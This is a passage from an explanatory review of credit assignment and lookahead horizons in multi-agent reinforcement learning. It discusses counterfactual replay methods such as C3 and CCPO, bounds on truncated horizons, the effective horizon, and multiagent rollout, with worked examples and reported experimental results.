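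*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such a replay is exact. The saved record must contain everything that affects what follows, including tool results, memory contents and the decision about who acts next. The program can redraw anything random from the correct probabilities, which adds noise but no bias. The guarantee fails if part of the situation is hidden. For example, if an agent has already booked the last seat on a train, restoring the conversation doesn't make the seat available again.

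Their method, C3, uses replay to train a team:

1. The agents complete a task, and the program saves the prefix before each message.
2. At each of these points, the same agent writes n alternative messages from the same prefix.
3. The later agents finish the task c times for each alternative, and the program averages the rewards.
4. The score of an alternative is its average reward minus the average for the *other* alternatives.
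5. A policy-gradient method makes messages with positive scores more likely.

This is a sampled version of the expected-action utility. If four alternatives average 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and each one's baseline is the mean of the other three, the first scores 1 − ⅓ ≈ 0.67 and the last 0 − ⅔ ≈ −0.67. Leaving an alternative out of its own baseline keeps the baseline independent of it. The later agents respond to the new message, so the score includes their reactions, which a replay with fixed teammates would leave out.

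Unlike the version described in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, this method has no default message, and it runs every continuation to the final reward.

### How reliable are the scores?

If σ² is the variance of the reward after a given message, the replay noise in one of C3's scores has the variance

σ² × n ÷ (c × (n − 1))

Chen and colleagues tested this formula on six teams that solve mathematics problems in 2 to 10 messages. The measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance. The formula has no term for the number of agents, but long chains may still be harder to score than short ones, because the difficulty depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences between the alternatives.

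The table gives both for the first message of each workflow, with four alternatives and four continuations each. The last column shows reliability, measured by comparing how two halves of the continuations rank the alternatives, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Workflow | Messages | Variance of the true values | Variance of a four-run average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
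| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents alternating | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Two parallel solvers | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its wording has little effect on the final answer. By these figures, reducing the noise to the size of the real differences would take about 65 continuations per alternative, compared with one or two in the two-agent chain. Later messages in the long chain may matter more, but the table doesn't cover them.

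Replaying every message also takes a lot of computation. With four alternatives to each message and four continuations of each alternative, a chain of ten agents has to write 760 messages in addition to the original ten. The number of extra messages grows roughly with the square of the chain's length rather than exponentially.

Chen and colleagues checked C3's scores for the two-agent chain against new data. At each of 100 decision points, they ran 16 fresh continuations for each of the four alternatives. C3's ranking from its own four continuations had an average correlation of 0.69 with this reference. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 matched the reference almost as closely as a repeat of the reference did.

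A critic trained on C3's rollouts from 400 other decision points reached a correlation of only 0.29, and training it on two or four times as much data did not bring it up to C3's level. This is good evidence for running the alternatives, but the two methods used different amounts of compute at the points being ranked. C3 ran 16 continuations for each point, while the critic ran none and generalised from other problems. All these correlations also leave out points where an estimate gave every alternative the same value, for example because the team always solved the problem.

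### Training with C3

In the main training experiment, one model wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. For each problem, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions for each plan. It compared the plans by the average success of their solutions, and each solution with the other three for the same plan. The two models therefore produced eight final answers with ten messages, while eight separate runs would take sixteen.

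Chen and colleagues compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and MAGRPO, which gives all messages in a run the same score. Each method had eight final answers per problem and five training runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, C3 scored 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. C3 and MAGRPO did not differ by a statistically significant amount on three other sets.

This experiment limited messages to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% on MATH500 before any training, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Part of the large gain under the shorter limit may therefore come from learning to write briefly. C3 still used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO under the longer limit, but that comparison used one trained model per method.

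C3 can only compare messages that the agents write. If a much better kind of plan has a 1% chance of appearing, a sample of two plans will include it for about one problem in fifty. As with the combination lock, an accurate average isn't enough to find the best action.

### Comparing with the solver alone

The thinker-and-solver method (CCPO) from *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* uses a simpler baseline. It runs the pair N times and the solver alone N times. With the paper's setting of N = 4, this takes 12 messages per problem, compared with 8 for a shared reward.

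The thinker's baseline for each joint run is a separate solo attempt by the solver. The solver has no baseline, because there is no answer without the solver. Its score mixes the joint and solo rewards, with more weight on the joint reward if the thinker has helped in the past.

Chen and colleagues point out that removing an agent measures the value of its presence rather than its choice of message. A solver that receives no plan is in a different situation from one that receives an average plan. In 52 cases from a three-agent team where the first agent's message had a strong influence, the reward with a message differed from the reward without one by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of this is sampling noise. The signed differences averaged only 0.02. This offset is the same for every message the agent might have written, so it doesn't change their order or bias the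 policy gradient, but it does matter when the scores are used to compare different agents.

A more serious difficulty is the noise from the solo attempts. Suppose four joint runs on one problem give 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the four solo attempts paired with them give 1, 0, 1 and 0. The thinker's credits are 0, 1, −1 and 0. The first message led to a correct answer and the last to a wrong one, but both receive a credit of 0 because of unrelated luck in the solo attempts.

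The paper proves that the solo baseline can reduce noise compared with using the raw joint reward. But CCPO then subtracts the thinker's average score over the four runs, and GRPO with a shared reward subtracts the average joint reward. These subtractions already remove most of the noise that a baseline shared by all four runs could remove. If the pair solves a problem 60% of the time and the solver alone 50%, subtracting a separate solo attempt from each run raises the variance from 0.24 to 0.49. Using the average of the four solo attempts would avoid most of this extra noise, but that average would be the same for all four runs, so the later subtraction would largely cancel it.

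The measured gains are small and uneven. With GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On AMC23, a much smaller set of mathematics problems, CCPO raised one model's score from 20% to 35% and lowered another's from 57.5% to 45%. With a different optimiser, a third model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't adjust for CCPO's extra computation. The experiments also don't test the thinker's credit and the solver's mixed score separately, so they don't show which of the two produced the gains.

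## How far ahead to look

Running every sampled alternative to the end of the episode takes a lot of computation and adds noise from everything that happens later. A designer can instead count only the first H steps after an action. A small H makes the scores faster to compute and less noisy, but they can miss late consequences.

### The error from stopping early

Suppose that every reward lies between −R and R, and that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. The ignored rewards start at step H, so their total is at most

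γ^H R + γ^(H+1) R + … = γ^H R ÷ (1 − γ)

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gives this bound for R = 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound starts at 100R and falls by only 1% per step. The table compares the bound with the drawbacks of looking further. The variance column assumes each step adds independent noise with a variance of 1.

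| Steps counted | Bound, as a share of its starting value | Variance of one sampled return | Action sequences, four moves per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.2 | 1.0 × 10⁶ |
| 100 | 37% | 43.5 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 459 | just under 1% | 50.2 | 2 × 10²⁷⁶ |

Exhaustive search is therefore hopeless long before the bound becomes small. Sampling avoids the exponential growth but has to cope with the rising variance.

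The bound is a worst case, and the error in a counterfactual utility is often much smaller. A counterfactual utility is the difference between two totals, so later rewards that are the same in both cancel. If an agent's choice stops affecting the team after ten steps, a horizon of ten causes no error, although the bound is still 90R. But if the ignored rewards differ as much as possible, the error in the difference is twice the bound. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify properties of a task's rewards and dynamics that limit the loss when the model is accurate.

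The designer can also add a learned value at the cut-off. If that value is wrong by at most ε, the error is at most γ^H ε.

### A payoff that comes late

Suppose a rover can either collect a rock worth 2 points now or switch on a drill that produces 10 points after 20 steps, whatever the rover does in between. With γ = 0.99, the drill's 10 points are worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 8.2 points now. The baseline gives both actions equal probability.

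| Steps counted | Value of rock | Value of drill | Baseline | Credit for rock | Credit for drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 2 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 21 or more | 2 | 8.2 | 5.1 | −3.1 | +3.1 |

The credit doesn't improve gradually as the horizon grows. A designer who tried horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps would get the same wrong answer each time and might conclude that the horizon doesn't matter.

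Counting more than 21 steps doesn't help either. If unrelated rewards add a variance of 1 per step, a return has a variance of 17 at 21 steps and 50 with no cut-off. Reducing the standard error of the comparison to one point then takes about 35 runs of each action at 21 steps and about 100 with no cut-off.

A short horizon can also leave out a later deduction. In the earlier example, an agent takes a 10-point token 20 steps before a teammate would have. If the horizon is 20 steps or fewer, the agent keeps all 10 points.

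Ruggeri and colleagues' method could help a designer choose H. It learns the expected reward at each future step separately, which shows when two actions lead to different results. The drill's expected reward minus the rock's is −2 immediately, zero for the next 19 steps and then +10. But they designed the method to explain an agent's decisions, and it shows a late reward only if someone has already chosen to look that far ahead.

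### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

Looking further ahead helps only if the predictions are good enough. If a model predicts each next state correctly 95% of the time, it gets a whole 10-step sequence right 60% of the time and a 20-step one right 36% of the time.

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter horizon can give better decisions even when computing time is unlimited. It distinguishes the discount factor used to measure success, γ_eval, from the one the agent uses for planning, γ. A discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for 0.99 and 2.5 for 0.6.

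Looking further ahead increases the risk of overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors in predicting what happens next can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some set of transition probabilities, and a few unrepresentative samples can then make a poor policy look best.

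With rewards between 0 and R, Jiang and colleagues prove that the loss from planning with the learned model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

R × [1/(1 − γ_eval) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √[ln(2SAΠ/δ) ÷ 2n]

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, n the number of samples for each state and action, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal at this γ. The proof assumes that the agent knows the rewards and only has to learn the transitions. A larger γ shrinks the first term, the loss from not looking far enough ahead, but increases the second, the loss from the inaccurate model. More data reduces the second term and so favours a longer horizon.

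The formula is much too loose for choosing γ in practice. With ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, 20 samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence, its bound on the loss is at least 99.8R for every γ, while the largest possible loss is 100R.

The experiments by Jiang and colleagues are better evidence. They generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and measured success with γ_eval = 0.99. For each task, they made 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random moves. The best planning discount rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. The best horizon was therefore only two or three steps, although rewards 100 steps away still mattered in these tasks.

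They found the same pattern with an accurate simulator and limited sampling. They tested UCT, a search algorithm that simulates trajectories from the current state and concentrates on promising branches, on a task whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, UCT always earned the most at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth grew with the number of trajectories.

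A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, which means planning with part of the data and testing the policy on the rest. In the random tasks, this performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size. But a small test set can make the world look more predictable than it is, which may favour a short-sighted policy.

One horizon may not suit every situation. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much model error accumulates around it, and reports more efficient learning than methods that use no model or use one in a fixed way.

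### Why some long tasks need little search

The number of steps an agent has to search is not the same as the number of steps whose rewards it has to count. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, separate the two with a simple algorithm:

1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. Try each sequence m times, acting at random afterwards until the episode ends, and average the total rewards.
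3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the procedure from the next step.

With A actions, the *effective horizon* is the smallest value of k + log_A m over all k, where m is the value that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy for that k. For an episode of T steps, the algorithm needs T² × A^(effective horizon) steps of experience.

In the drill example, k = 1 is enough, because the random moves after the first choice don't affect the payoff. Suppose instead that the drill works only if the rover picks the right one of four settings at each of the next five steps. Random choices succeed once in 1,024 attempts, so the drill appears to be worth 0.01 points and the rock looks better. The search has to cover the first choice and four of the five settings before the drill's estimated value, 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 (ignoring the discount), exceeds the rock's. The difficulty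 depends much more on how many correct decisions the payoff requires than on how long it is delayed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 deterministic tasks from video games and grid worlds, where the same actions always led to the same result. Each task was 10 to 200 steps long. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always taking the action that would give the best average result if all later moves were random. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

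For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. With three actions, the formula gives about 180 million steps of experience, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for a task of this length. PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network) each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

Across the tasks, predictions based on the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual learning time and were typically wrong by a factor of 31. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried predictions based on how many steps of reward an agent must count if it ignores all later rewards. These had a correlation of 0.69 and were typically wrong by a factor of 110,000. They overestimate the difficulty of tasks with delayed rewards because they include no way to estimate what lies beyond the cut-off except searching further.

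The result also holds in many tasks with some randomness. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests the same tasks with a 25% chance that each action is replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the tasks, k = 1 was still enough to get at least 95% of the best possible return. The paper also introduces a learning algorithm that uses only this kind of shallow search. The algorithm succeeded in 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none that both failed to solve.

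These are single-agent benchmarks, and computing the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the task's states. Still, the results suggest that a designer should shorten the search before discarding later rewards. For a team, even a one-step search can be too large, because ten agents with four actions each have over a million joint actions.

### Choosing one agent's action at a time

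*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) reduces this number by letting the agents choose in turn. In one example, a team of spiders chases a fly on a grid, and each spider can move in four directions or stay still. Ten spiders have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint moves, but if they choose in turn, the team compares 10 × 5 = 50 options. In general, n agents with |A| actions each compare n|A| options instead of |A|ⁿ.

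The method starts from a *base policy*, which can be as simple as moving towards the fly by the shortest path. At each step:

1. The first agent simulates each of its actions. It assumes that its teammates follow the base policy now and that everyone follows it afterwards. It keeps the best action.
2. The second agent does the same, with the first agent's new choice fixed. The others follow in order.
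3. The team carries out the chosen actions and starts again from the new situation.

Bertsekas proves that the resulting policy is never worse than the base policy on average. To see why, write Q for the team's average future result, b₁, b₂, b₃ for three agents' base actions and a₁, a₂, a₃ for their new ones. Then

Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) − Q(b₁, b₂, b₃) = [Q(a₁, b₂, b₃) − Q(b₁, b₂, b₃)]

+ [Q(a₁, a₂, b₃) − Q(a₁, b₂, b₃)]

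+ [Q(a₁, a₂, a₃) − Q(a₁, a₂, b₃)]

No bracket can be negative, because each agent could have kept its base action. Applying the same argument to every later step completes the proof. Each bracket is also a clamped utility that replaces one agent's new action with its base action, so here the agents' credits add up exactly to the team's gain, although the split depends on the order in which the agents choose.

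The guarantee holds only if the values of Q are accurate, all agents know the current state, and each agent communicates its choice to the agents that follow. If the simulations stop early, the guarantee holds only up to an error.

The method can miss improvements that require two agents to change their actions together. In the earlier boulder example, if the base policy is to collect rocks, the first rover calculates that trying to lift the boulder alone would lower the total from 6 to 3, so it stays with its rock. The second rover does the same. Comparing all four joint actions would have shown that lifting together earns 20 points.

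Bertsekas considers it unlikely in practice that a base policy will be one that no agent can improve alone, since a base policy is usually a simple rule. The risk is greater if the base policy comes from earlier training, which often stops at such a policy. Repeating the method has the same limit, because his proof shows only that it converges to a policy of this kind.

Agents that choose simultaneously to avoid waiting for each other can do worse than the base policy. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team's penalty is 0 if they differ, 1 if both choose 0, and 2 if both choose 1. Under the base policy, both choose 0. If they choose simultaneously, each expects the other to stay at 0 and switches to 1, so the penalty rises from 1 to 2. If they choose in turn, only the first switches, and the penalty falls to 0.

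*Multiagent Rollout and Policy Iteration for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on robots repairing a network of 32 locations with partly hidden damage. Under the base policy, each robot repaired its current location or moved towards the nearest damage.

| Robots | Cost of base policy | Cost when robots choose in turn | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,347 | 992 | 81% |
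| 10 | 4,667 | 799 | 83% |

With four robots, having each robot choose its action in turn did nearly as well as searching all joint actions. The full search could not handle teams of eight or ten, so nobody knows how much coordination those teams missed. A competing method with a longer, sparser search did worse with four robots. Bhattacharya and colleagues partly attribute this to poor value estimates, which fits the finding that deep search needs enough samples.

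*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) applies the idea to computer services that run as several copies, where an agent for each copy decides when to restart it. With 70 copies, there are about 10²¹ joint decisions but only 140 individual options. The method gives the agents precomputed signals about their teammates' choices so that they can choose in parallel. It outperformed the restart policies in current use, both in simulation and on real machines.

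Hammar and Li also give a bound for a search over all joint actions. With a discount factor α and a search of ℓ steps, the new policy's cost exceeds the base policy's by at most α^ℓ ε, where ε depends on the errors in the estimated costs. Each extra step multiplies this bound by α, while the search grows exponentially with ℓ.

### Experiments that vary the horizon

In recent experiments, looking further ahead sometimes helps a lot and sometimes adds nothing. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tests neural networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. Each network ranks an expert's action sequence against 100 random ones by how close it predicts each will come to a goal 20 steps away. The table gives the expert's average rank on four tasks, where 0 means ahead of every random sequence and 50 is the rank expected by chance.

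| Steps simulated | Network trained on 5-step predictions | Network trained on 20-step predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.9 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

On a drawer-closing task, simulating five steps put the expert at 75 and 95, well below chance. As with the drill, too short a horizon made the better choice look worse. Simulating 20 steps helped because these networks, even the one trained on only five steps, were accurate enough over that horizon.

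By contrast, *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) found in one test that looking one step ahead was enough for a program that teaches language-model agents when to gather more information before answering. Playing alone, with exact probabilities for the hidden facts, the program answered correctly in 97.5% of 756 games, after an average of 5.7 steps. With random steps in place of its lookahead, it answered correctly in 56.2%, after an average of 15.1 steps. Looking two steps ahead gave the same results in all 500 games where the comparison applied. A useful clue improves the program's probabilities immediately, so its value probably shows up without a deeper search.

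*Co2PO* (2026) varies how far ahead teams of agents receive hazard warnings during training, comparing horizons of 0, 3, 5 and 8 steps over three million training steps each. On tasks where several agents jointly control a moving body, every nonzero horizon lowered the average safety cost and slightly raised the reward, and eight steps did best. The number of environments within the safety budget rose from four to five out of seven. On harder tasks with several goals, eight steps brought no further improvement, and most methods remained over budget.

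*Discovering Lattice Reduction Strategies via Self-Play* (2026) reports that learning on a mathematical problem improved when the search could extend a sequence by up to four or eight steps at a time, instead of one. But the comparison has only 11 runs, with one or two for each setting. The paper warns that long extensions may also commit the search to sequences it should have checked, making the resulting values unreliable.

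None of these experiments varies the credit horizon in a team of language models, where episodes can be very long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, the first turn still receives about 53% of the final reward. If the same discount applies per token, the first token receives about 10⁻⁵⁷² of it. Giving every token the full final reward avoids this decay, but then a wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

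The credit horizon is also separate from how far ahead a language model plans. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) contrasts agents that choose one tool call at a time with agents that write a full plan first and revise it if a step fails. Either kind of agent could receive credit for one turn or for the whole episode. An agent that plans only one call ahead may still need credit from the final answer, because an early search can determine whether that answer is right.
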